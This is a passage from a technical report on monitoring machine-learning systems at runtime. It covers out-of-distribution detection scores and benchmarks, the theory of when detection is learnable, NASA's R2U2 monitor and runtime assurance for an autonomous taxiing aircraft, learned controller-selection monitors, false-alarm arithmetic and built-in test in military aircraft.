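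| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 2.24 |
| (10, 8, 8) | 0.79 | 10.24 |
| (9.14, 9.14, 9.14) | 0.33 | 10.24 |

The second row adds 8 to every logit in the first. This multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the softmax but raises the log-sum-exp by 8. An energy monitor with a threshold of 5 would flag the first image and accept the second, while a softmax monitor must treat them the same. In the third row, all three classes have strong and equal support. A softmax monitor would probably flag this image, and an energy monitor would accept it. A photograph of three familiar objects might produce logits like these.

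The third method measures distance in feature space. Developers run the training images through the network and record the mean feature vector μ(c) of each class, together with a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features z, the Mahalanobis score is

s = −min over c of (z − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ(c))

This score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured in units of normal variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, an image 3 units from the mean on only the first feature has a squared distance of 9. An image 3 units away on only the second has a squared distance of 1, because that much variation is ordinary for that feature. Another version uses the distance to the nearest training examples instead of the nearest class mean.

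The fourth method trains several networks from different random starting points and checks whether they agree. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when it is spread evenly. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

If two networks each assign 50 per cent to each of two classes, their average prediction is also 50–50. Its entropy is 0.69 nats, all of which comes from the uncertainty within each network's prediction. If one network instead assigns 100 per cent to the first class and the other assigns 100 per cent to the second, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement between the networks. Researchers call uncertainty within the predictions aleatoric, meaning that the data are ambiguous, and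 disagreement between them epistemic, meaning that the training data do not determine which model is right.

### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar data. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low. To have the classifier answer 95 per cent of its inputs, the developer scores a held-out set of images and sets the threshold at the fifth percentile of the scores. With 1,000 images, the threshold is just above the 50th lowest score.

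This needs no unfamiliar images, so a developer can do it before delivery. But it only ensures that the monitor will flag about 5 per cent of familiar images. How many unfamiliar images it flags depends on how low they score, which the developer can't know without trying some.

Researchers summarise the result as the false positive rate at a 95 per cent true positive rate, or FPR@95, but they disagree about which images are the positives. Li and colleagues count familiar images as positive, so they set the threshold at which the monitor accepts 95 per cent of them and report the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts unfamiliar images as positive, so it sets the threshold at which the monitor detects 95 per cent of them and reports the share of familiar images that the monitor wrongly flags.

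A figure of 60 per cent is bad under either convention. Under the first, the monitor lets through 600 of every 1,000 unfamiliar images. Under the second, it catches nearly all unfamiliar images but also sends 600 of every 1,000 familiar ones to an analyst. The second threshold is harder to set in practice, because the developer needs a sample of the unfamiliar images that the system will meet. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not require a choice between the conventions, but a deployed monitor has to use a single threshold. The proportion of its alarms that are false will also depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

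### What the benchmarks found

OpenOOD v1.5 is a standard set of tests for comparing these methods. Its largest test uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The familiar test images are 45,000 others from ImageNet. The unfamiliar ones come from five datasets, which Zhang and colleagues divide into a "near" group, which includes the 5,879 hand-picked images of NINCO, and a "far" group, which includes close-ups of textures.

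Zhang and colleagues put much of their work into making the tests fair. Some earlier researchers had tuned their detectors on the same images they later used to report results, so Zhang's team provides separate unfamiliar images for tuning, from categories that do not appear in the test. The team also admits a mistake in the first version of OpenOOD, which allowed the unfamiliar categories used in training to overlap with those in the test, so a detector could learn to recognise them.

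Zhang and colleagues compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, and none did best on every dataset. Detectors often had a much higher AUROC on the far out-of-distribution datasets than on the near ones. That gap is less informative than it looks, because for ImageNet the researchers grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for the detectors.

Pugnana and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about abstaining classifiers. They tested 18 methods on 44 image and tabular datasets and judged them on five criteria, including behaviour on OOD inputs. Some methods add an extra output for abstention, some train a second part of the network to decide which inputs to answer, and some only put a threshold on a score such as the maximum softmax probability. No method was clearly best, and most did not differ significantly. Training a network to abstain therefore seems to have no general advantage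 over putting a threshold on a score that every classifier already produces.

Benchmarks have since spread to other fields. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) is a benchmark for medical imaging, with data that include 503 stained tissue slides from ten domains. Li and colleagues looked for cases where the scores fail, and they provide the most useful recent figures for ordinary classifiers.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Type of score | Result |
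|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks | Dogs | Mahalanobis distance | AUROC 0.537 |
| ImageNet images with more than one valid label | ImageNet-OOD | Logit-based | AUROC about 0.6 |
| ImageNet | Several image datasets | Logit-based, average over 14 models | Over 60% of unfamiliar images accepted |
| Multi-NLI sentence pairs | SNLI sentence pairs | Uncertainty-based | Over 95% accepted |
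| Multi-NLI sentence pairs | QNLI question pairs | Uncertainty-based | Over 92% accepted |

The last three rows use a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of the familiar data. With an uninformative score, that threshold would also accept 95 per cent of the unfamiliar data, so the two language results are close to chance.

### Why the scores fail

The network had learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 per cent accuracy, but that task did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, which explains the first row of the table. This is an instance of the limitation that the National Academies described for scores read from a model's internals.

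Li and colleagues tried to measure how much of the problem comes from such missing information. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a new linear classifier on the networks' features for images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Even with this advantage, which no real monitor has, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. The researchers treated what it missed as irreducible error, and found more than 5 per cent of it even in the largest model they tested, an image network pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is probably too strong, because a linear classifier can only separate groups with a flat boundary and a more flexible one might find differences that it missed.

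They also found that unhelpful features weaken detection. When they restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that best separated the familiar from the unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what the system will encounter can't choose them in advance.

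Another difficulty is that logits measure uncertainty between known classes, which can be high for a familiar image and low for an unfamiliar one. An ordinary ImageNet photograph of a desk, a keyboard and a mouse may have three valid labels, so its maximum softmax probability is low. Conversely, the networks were as confident about images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images.

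Several popular fixes help less than hoped. Outlier exposure, for example, trains the classifier on additional unfamiliar images and rewards it for assigning equal probability to every category on those images. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this improved detection on most datasets of new categories, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the additional images. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered images of familiar categories, which it should still have recognised.

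An "anything else" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

They argue that ensembles can't solve the problem even in principle. As the amount of familiar data grows, the members of an ensemble should converge on the same model and stop disagreeing, even about unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, which estimated the uncertainty of a single linear layer on top of fixed features, detection did get worse with more data. The argument is weaker for whole networks, because many different settings of a large network's weights can fit the familiar data equally well, and the resulting networks may still disagree about other inputs.

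Developers can train a model of how probable each input is instead of using a classifier, but even a good model of familiar data may detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. Li and colleagues show why with a one-dimensional example. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data treats −2 and 2 as equally improbable, although an input of −2 is almost certainly familiar. This model has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose mean is far below zero, ranks lower values as more familiar and reaches 0.92, the best possible. Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on how probable it is under both distributions, and the developer has data from only one.

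### When detection can be learned

Theoretical work also starts from that missing distribution. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, which won an award at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues asked under what conditions any algorithm could succeed. They extended the results in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

In their formulation, the learner sees labelled examples from a familiar distribution only. In use, an unknown share α of inputs comes from a second distribution, and the system has to classify the familiar inputs and reject the others. For a rule h, the overall risk, or expected loss, is

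R_α(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h)

where R_in is the risk on familiar inputs and R_out the risk on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable for a collection of such pairs of distributions if some algorithm gets ever closer to the lowest achievable risk as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the collection.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires

min R_α = (1 − α) × min R_in + α × min R_out

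for every α below 1. In other words, one rule has to do both jobs as well as two specialised rules would. (The exact statement uses the infimum, since a minimum may not exist.)

Overlap between the distributions breaks this condition, as a small example shows. Suppose there is one familiar class, and the monitor receives only a whole-number brightness reading. Familiar images are equally likely to have any reading from 1 to 6, and unfamiliar images any reading from 5 to 10. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar images, and a rule that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar images, so the right-hand side is zero. But if half the images are unfamiliar, readings of 5 and 6 are equally likely to come from either group, and every rule gets at least one-sixth of all images wrong. The best rule for those readings also depends on α. The monitor should accept them if most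 images are familiar and reject them if most are not, but it cannot learn which is the case from familiar training data alone.

Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. In ordinary supervised learning, a learner is normally guaranteed to succeed with enough data if its family of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet this condition. Fang and colleagues show that detection can still be impossible for such a family if every input is rejected by at least one of its rules and there is no upper limit on how many inputs a rule may accept. A learner can't tell from the training examples exactly where the familiar region ends, and unfamiliar inputs may lie in the gaps between those examples.

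They also identify conditions that make detection learnable again:

- If the two distributions do not overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, a sufficiently large network can learn to detect OOD inputs.
- If a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and the space of inputs is closed and bounded, detection is learnable provided that the familiar classes are. A method based on the nearest training examples then approaches the best possible result.
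- If only a finite number of familiar distributions is possible, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule can come as close as desired to the lowest risk on the familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them.

The first condition holds for digital images, but this helps little in practice. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels has about 10 to the power of 1,888 possible versions, so a training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them. Fang and colleagues regard detecting unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones as an open question, and conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

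Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic because they also consider a weaker kind of success, non-uniform learnability. It requires that the algorithm eventually stop with an accurate rule, though nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will take. Under uniform learnability, one can state in advance how many examples are enough for every case in the collection. They prove that separate distributions are not sufficient even for non-uniform learnability, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. However, detection is non-uniformly learnable if there is a minimum distance between the two distributions, and uniformly learnable if the size of the familiar region also has a known limit.

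Their procedure accepts an input only if the training data rule out its being unfamiliar. If the minimum distance is τ, it accepts everything within τ of a training example. Such a monitor never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples fill the region. But the number of examples needed to fill a region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is a good reason to measure distance in a low-dimensional feature space rather than between pixels.

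But the minimum distance must then exist in the feature space. Cats and dogs look different in photographs, but their features in the three-class network were indistinguishable. The favourable theorem may therefore apply to the images but not to the score that a monitor computes.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) notes that OOD detection with only two classes, familiar and unfamiliar, amounts to learning from positive examples alone, a problem Natarajan began to study in 1987.

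### Novelty and error

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss more than half of a classifier's errors. Suppose the aircraft model from earlier labels 1,000 images, of which 900 show familiar conditions and 100 show snow, which was absent from training. It labels 95 per cent of the familiar images and 60 per cent of the snowy ones correctly, so it makes 45 errors on familiar images and 40 on snowy ones. A detector with an AUROC of 1 for novelty can flag all 100 snowy images and no others. Rejecting the flagged images removes 40 of the 85 errors but also discards 60 correct labels, and the other 45 errors still reach the user.

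Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue on these grounds that researchers should judge runtime monitors by whether they discard incorrect predictions. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection, and report from experiments on popular datasets that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts their definition. Dario and colleagues make the same distinction for their landing system and describe OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for error.

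How rough it is depends on the type of shift. A semantic shift brings in a class that the model has no label for, such as a new type of aircraft, so whatever label the model gives is wrong. If the 100 unfamiliar images had shown a new type, the perfect detector would have caught 100 of 145 errors and discarded no correct answers. A covariate shift changes how familiar classes look, as snow does, and the model may still label them correctly. Lohn (2020) found in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that accuracy falls gradually as inputs move away from the training data, so there may be no clear boundary beyond which the answers become useless. He also noted that the best ImageNet classifiers of the time failed more than 1% of the time on familiar images, far too often for most safety-critical standards.

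The distinction between detecting novelty and catching errors also changes what some of the evidence against OOD scores means. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither), so a model that accepts SNLI pairs as in-distribution may well be labelling them correctly. Flagging an image with several valid labels is a false alarm if the aim is to detect novelty, but it may be useful if the aim is to catch errors, because an analyst may need to check that image. Li and colleagues are right that softmax scores measure doubt between known classes, but that doubt is relevant to someone who wants to know whether an answer is right.

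"Out of model scope" also varies in meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output has been shown to depend. An image can look valid and produce a confident output even when those features are missing. This check tests whether a prediction has its usual basis, so it could reject a correct prediction made without those features or accept a wrong one based on them.

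### What defenders of the scores can reply

One reply is to define the task more carefully. In what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, a good monitor flags only images from categories the classifier wasn't given. It accepts a blurry photograph of a dog if dogs are among the classifier's categories. This removes much of the objection, because the classifier is certain to mislabel an image from a new category. However, they found that all current approaches struggled with the full-spectrum test. They also found that data augmentation, which trains the classifier on altered copies of its images, helped in both the standard and the full-spectrum test.

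Developers can also keep the same scores but judge them by how well they predict errors. Dario and colleagues point out that many detectors built to find novelty can equally be used for this purpose, and that developers can choose among them by that standard. This may not work, because, as Pugnana and colleagues warn, the maximum softmax probability may be high for mistakes as well as for correct answers. ConfidNet, one of the methods in their benchmark, addresses this by training a second network to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, which should be low when the classifier is wrong. But that network also learns from labelled examples, which need to include some that the classifier got wrong.

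Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the impossibility theorems imply because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This is plausible, but a developer has to check whether the same properties hold where the system will be used.

An imperfect monitor may also be worth having. In Li and colleagues' tests, monitors using logit-based scores flagged on average fewer than 40 per cent of unfamiliar images, but only 5 per cent of familiar ones. If an analyst has time to look at the flagged images, such a monitor is useful and takes almost no extra computation. Lohn also sees value in imperfect detection for systems that can fall back on a safe state, but considers OOD detection less valuable as automation increases and there is nobody to take over. A driverless vehicle could still rely less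 on a doubtful camera and more on radar or lidar, provided that those sensors do not fail in the same conditions.

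## An aircraft that monitors its own vision network and diagnoses its faults

A taxiing aircraft is a good candidate for self-monitoring because it can safely stop if something goes wrong. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have worked on autonomous centreline tracking, in which a neural network uses camera images to keep an uncrewed aircraft in the middle of a runway. Their monitor checks for specific problems that the engineers found in a simulator, such as an afternoon shadow on the runway or dirt on one part of the lens, rather than scoring how unfamiliar an image is.

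*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes the basic design. The network estimates the cross-track error (the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's direction and the line) from each image. A simple controller turns these estimates into steering commands, and another keeps the aircraft rolling at a low, constant speed. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) extends the design from one network to two. All the tests in both papers took place in X-Plane, a flight simulator.

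### Mapping where the network works

Before the aircraft goes into service, SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) runs the tracking system in the simulator under many conditions and builds a statistical model of the results. Testing every combination of conditions isn't practical because each trip down the runway takes about three minutes. Twenty starting positions, twenty headings and ten times of day would make 4,000 trips, or 200 hours of simulation.

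SYSAI therefore uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. It fits a model to the trips it has run so far, uses the model to find the conditions whose outcome would be most informative, runs a trip under those conditions, and updates the model. The model consists of regression trees, which divide the space of conditions into regions and fit a simple function in each. SYSAI can favour tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, so the model becomes detailed there and stays coarse elsewhere. If trips that start 2 metres from the line always succeed and trips that start 15 metres away always fail, a test at 8 metres is more informative than another at 2 metres.

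A trip counts as a failure if the cross-track error ever exceeds a chosen limit. Almost no trips succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet (about 12 metres), and all did with 50 feet. Aircraft that started to the left of the line did better than those that started to the right. For the 40-foot limit, SYSAI drew a boundary around the combinations of starting position and heading from which the aircraft should stay within the limit. This boundary is an operating envelope, like a flight envelope, because the permitted heading depends on the position.

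He and his colleagues then varied the time of day. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9 a.m., and it did badly on the darker images from earlier in the morning. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the system mostly stopped working. The researchers also simulated dirt on the lens by putting a black square over different parts of the image. In many places the square made little difference, but near the horizon and near the front wheel it created a serious risk of failure. They suspect that the network uses the area near the wheel to find the runway markings.

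He and Schumann compared two networks. The first was good overall but had a small bias when the aircraft was left of the line. The second was better on the left but made large errors far to the right. Both worked well enough when connected to the rest of the system, because the controller could compensate for their errors. A monitor that raised an alarm at every slight error would therefore mostly interrupt trips that were going to succeed.

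### Turning the map into checks

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is the onboard monitor. It reads signals from the aircraft, the camera and the network, once a second in this case, and checks them against requirements written as formulas in temporal logic. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always" and "for the last ten seconds" to ordinary logic. The requirements fall into five groups.

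| What the requirement is about | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of the aircraft | Near the right edge of the runway, the aircraft must not keep pointing further right |
| Performance of the whole system | The aircraft must not weave or vibrate as it follows the line |
| Performance of the network | The network's outputs must not freeze or jump about |
| Environment | The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m., on approved runways |
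| Failures | Dirt must not stay over a sensitive part of the camera image |

SYSAI supplies many of the numbers in these formulas. To check the starting position quickly, R2U2 replaces the boundary that SYSAI found with a simple shape, such as an ellipse.

To check for dirt, a conventional image-processing routine first finds the blocked parts of the image, and R2U2 compares them with SYSAI's map of sensitive areas. R2U2 adds up the overlaps, giving more weight to the riskier areas, and compares the total with a threshold. Temporal formulas then filter out brief obstructions and account for other circumstances, so that darkness, for example, does not count as dirt. Without the map, the monitor would have to shut the network down for any spot above a certain size, and He and colleagues expect that this would cause many false alarms.

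Some of the checks are weaker than they look. The time limit is a proxy for lighting, but the sun's position at 2:30 p.m. depends on the season and the place. Even in the simulator, the limit seems too late. He and Schumann report that performance drops after 2 p.m., and in the 2022 paper it was satisfactory only until about 1 p.m. The check for an aircraft drifting right relies on the network's own estimates of position and heading, so it passes if the network wrongly places the aircraft on the centreline.

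Neither paper reports how many failures R2U2 caught or how many false alarms it raised. The simulations are good evidence that time of day and dirt affect the network, but they don't measure how well the monitor works.

The list also can't include problems that nobody thought of. A familiarity score might catch some of them. Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, tried one on another prototype taxiing system. They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into a few numbers, z₁ to z_κ. In training, each of these numbers should come to follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their confidence score is

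conf(z) = exp(−½ × the mean of the zᵢ²)

An image at the centre of the distribution scores 1, and unusual images score closer to 0. Byun and Rayadurgam show four example images: a normal view, the end of the runway, skid marks and the runway's edge. The scores roughly matched how common each kind of view was in the training data. Four examples can't establish an error rate, though, and the averaging could hide a problem. With eight numbers, an image that is four standard deviations out on one and exactly average on the others scores 0.37. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations out on all eight scores 0.32, so it would count as less familiar. A mechanic also can't tell from a low score whether to clean the lens or wait for better light.

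### Runtime assurance

Once R2U2 raises an alarm, something other than the network has to steer the aircraft. This arrangement is called runtime assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture. An advanced controller that performs well but hasn't been fully verified normally runs the system. A monitor checks it, and a switching rule determines when a simpler, trusted controller takes over. The trusted controller may be slow or limited, but engineers can verify it by conventional means. They then don't have to prove that the neural network is always right, only that the monitor will detect problems and switch controllers in time.

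The NASA design follows ASTM F3269, an aviation standard for runtime assurance. The standard treats the network's output as untrusted even when its inputs are sound, and requires a conventional software monitor that engineers certify separately. He and colleagues suggest that the fallback could be a simple method such as dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

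Timing the alarm is difficult because the monitor has to ignore brief deviations. One of the 2022 formulas raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts for more than ten seconds. At 5 metres per second, the top speed in the paper's example rule, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves sideways at 0.87 metres per second. If it starts on the centreline, it will be 8.7 metres away when the alarm sounds, and the fallback will have about four seconds to correct the course before the aircraft reaches a 40-foot (12.2-metre) limit. At 15 degrees, the aircraft would pass the limit before the alarm sounded, unless another check caught the error first. A shorter delay would give the fallback more time, but the monitor would also flag more of the brief deviations that the controller corrects by itself.

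The monitor can also be too strict. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) gives the extreme case of a monitor that warns about every input. The network is then safe, but the system is of little use.

He and Schumann add a second network to keep more of the performance. If the active network fails a requirement, R2U2 checks whether the other can perform the task, and it switches to the trusted fallback only if neither can. The second network is worse overall but less sensitive to dirt, so the system switches to it when dirt covers an area that affects the first. Further rules prevent repeated switching, and the switch can be gradual to avoid sudden steering movements.

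This gives up some of the assurance that Simplex offers. He and Schumann say that R2U2 provides assurance that the newly activated network will perform safely, but nobody has verified that network, so the assurance depends on simulator results. Choosing between the networks is also partly circular, because the system should use one network to the left of the line and the other to the right, but it gets the aircraft's position from the active network. If that network puts the aircraft on the wrong side, the system may keep using the wrong network. GPS could help, and the design includes a navigation component, but the researchers do not treat its measurements as verified.

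### What the Pentagon's guidebook recommends

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which programmes don't have to follow, recommends runtime assurance and lists R2U2 as a resource. It describes runtime assurance as a deterministic wrapper around the autonomous system, with the authority to intervene and bring the system to a safe condition. The wrapper should monitor hardware and software in real time, detect anomalies, respond with anything from an alert to a shutdown, and record data for later diagnosis. It should also work with any algorithm that fits its interface.

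The guidebook presents the wrapper mainly as a way to make testing safer. If the wrapper can recover a vehicle that goes wrong, testers can try riskier manoeuvres and learn more about where the system fails. But the guidebook also says that it is very difficult to work out a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. SYSAI addresses this problem, although its published examples vary only a few conditions at a time. The wrapper also needs computing power and its own verification. The guidebook suggests that the wrapper might use machine learning to detect anomalies, but engineers would then have to verify a learned component inside the wrapper, which is meant to protect against the failures of another learned component.

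Cognitive instrumentation, which Haugh and colleagues described in 2018, is the recording of a system's internal states. The guidebook treats it as a separate method and recommends that developers build in tools to record sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision, during both testing and operation. These records should help testers trace an error to its source, whereas runtime assurance can respond to an error without identifying the source.

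It is the less developed of the two methods. The guidebook says that resources for it are lacking and that it may not be enough to make an AI component understandable. The NASA design could in principle read the network's internal values, but the case studies used only the network's outputs, along with measurements of the image and the aircraft.

### Monitors that learn which controller to trust

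The NASA engineers turned test results into rules by hand, but a monitor can also learn directly from tests. In *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models*, Torfah and Seshia trained monitors to predict from a series of observations whether a vehicle is about to leave its operating envelope. Such a warning would give the fallback more time.

Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, train a monitor to choose among several neural-network controllers. The monitor uses context such as the weather, time of day, type of road and distance to the car ahead to select the controller that seems least likely to break a safety rule. If even that controller seems too risky, the monitor switches to a fail-safe controller, as in Simplex.

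For each controller c, the monitor estimates the probability of a violation in context ξ by logistic regression:

P(violation | c, ξ) = σ(θ_c · ξ)

The context ξ is a list of numbers, θ_c is a list of weights for that controller, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To learn the weights, the system repeatedly picks the controller and context for which its estimate is most uncertain, runs a simulation, records whether the car broke the rule, and updates the estimate. This saves a lot of testing, because the monitors learned from 1,000 simulations, while the simpler of the two driving scenarios alone had 2,100 combinations of 140 contexts and 15 controllers.

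A simple logistic model adds up the effects of the features. If rain and darkness were dangerous only together, the model could represent this only if the context included a feature for the combination. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues note that a neural network could supply more complex features.

They also prove a bound on the monitor's regret, defined as the largest gap, over all contexts, between the violation probability of the chosen controller and that of the best available one. If the logistic model is correct, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/√T, where T is the number of simulations. Going from 1,000 simulations to 100,000 would reduce it by a factor of about six. The car can still be unsafe when regret is low. If even the best controller breaks the rule on 60 per cent of trips in heavy rain, a monitor that always picks it has zero regret. Safety then depends on handing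 over to the fail-safe at the right time.

The researchers tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car broke the rule if it left its lane for more than 30 simulation steps or, in the harder scenario, if it crashed. They used three sets of controllers:

- When each controller specialised in different conditions and together they handled all the conditions tested, averaging their outputs failed in more than half of the simulations in the easier scenario and almost 90 per cent in the harder one. Selecting by context raised the success rate by about 30 per cent even without the fail-safe.
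- When the tests included conditions that no controller had trained for, every method failed in more than half of the simulations without the fail-safe. A mixture of experts, which uses a neural network to weight the controllers' outputs, did as well as the contextual monitor or slightly better. The contextual monitor overtook it when the researchers let it use the fail-safe and accepted 5 per cent of unnecessary handovers.
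- When all the controllers had trained on the full range of conditions, averaging did slightly better than selection in the easier scenario. The monitor needed the fail-safe, with at least 10 per cent of unnecessary handovers, to come out ahead.

Selection therefore helps most when the controllers have different strengths, but it still left many failures. With the specialised controllers, the success rate reached at most 80 per cent in the easier scenario and 70 per cent in the harder one, when as many as 30 per cent of handovers to the fail-safe were unnecessary by the researchers' measure. A real car would also have to detect the weather and the distance to other vehicles, whereas the experiments defined the weather by the simulator's presets. In a smaller test with one controller trained for heavy rain at noon and another for heavy rain at sunset, the monitors sometimes chose the wrong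 one, although the two performed almost equally well.

### How many alarms are real

Failures were common in these driving tests, so a monitor could be worthwhile even with a fairly high rate of false alarms. In a system that rarely fails, most alarms are false even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose there is a fault in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the monitor detects 99 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it will detect 99 of the 100 faults but also raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be real.

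In general, if p is the share of checks with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows how the result changes with a better monitor.

| Monitor | Faults found, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 1% false alarms | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 100% detection, 1% false alarms | 100 | 999 | 9% |
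| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Two failed checks in a row required | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Better detection makes almost no difference, because nearly all the alarms come from the 99,900 checks without a fault. Requiring two failed checks in a row helps a great deal, provided that faults last for at least two checks and errors in successive checks are independent. This is why the R2U2 formulas include delays. Without a delay, at one check per second and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a three-minute taxi run would have an 84 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. But errors often aren't independent. If the monitor mistakes a patch of glare for dirt, it will probably make the same mistake a second later, so the second check adds very little.

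The same monitor would be much more useful where faults are common. In a repair shop where 1 part in 20 is faulty, 84 per cent of its alarms would be real. The harm each kind of mistake does also matters. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that a car that stops for no reason probably does less harm than one that hits a pedestrian.

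### Built-in test in military aircraft

Military aircraft already diagnose many of their own faults through built-in test, the circuits and software that check the equipment and report fault codes. Engineers specify what each component should do, such as supply a certain voltage, and the test compares the component with that specification. This is conventional diagnostics, in which no learned model judges its own answers. But built-in test raises the same practical questions as an AI monitor, and maintainers have established ways of measuring its performance.

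The fault detection rate is the share of real faults that the test finds. The fault isolation rate is the share of detected faults that the test traces to the right component or a small enough group of components. Engineers usually report false alarms as the average number of flight hours between them.

A high detection rate, given without the isolation and false alarm rates, can make a built-in test sound much better than it is. Suppose an aircraft has a real fault every 20 flight hours, and its built-in test detects 90 per cent of faults, isolates 80 per cent of those to a single component, and raises a false alarm every 2 flight hours. In 100 flight hours, the test would on average detect 4.5 of the 5 real faults and isolate 3.6, but it would also raise 50 false alarms. Only about 8 per cent of its alarms would be real, and fewer than 7 per cent would lead the mechanic to the right component.

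Even conventional equipment can take many years to meet its targets for failures and repairs. The F-35A fighter passed 75,000 flight hours in July 2018, when its reliability and maintainability figures should have matured, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that they still fell short of the required values. These figures cover all failures and repairs, so they do not show how much of the shortfall came from poor diagnosis. Mechanics also need reliable instructions for troubleshooting fault codes, and in 2016 the F-35 programme was behind in verifying its instructions.

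Built-in test has a major advantage over a monitor for a neural network, because the components it checks usually have specifications. A camera that should deliver 30 images a second and delivers none is broken. When the centreline network misreads a shadow, the camera, processor and software may all be working as designed. The error comes from what the network learned, so a mechanic cannot fix it by replacing a component.

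### Rules that predict a classifier's errors

Shakarian and colleagues have developed a method for finding errors of this second kind. It uses error-detection rules, each of which marks a particular label as probably wrong when a particular condition holds. For the aircraft recogniser, a rule might flag the label "bomber" when the image shows a civilian airport. The condition could come from metadata, another model's output or known facts about the subject. An algorithm uses labelled examples to choose conditions that catch many errors without rejecting too many correct labels.

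Simple arithmetic shows when a rule is worth using. Let P be the classifier's precision for a label, s the share of those labels that the rule flags, and c the share of flagged labels that are really wrong. If the system discards the flagged labels, the precision of the rest is

(P − s × (1 − c)) / (1 − s)

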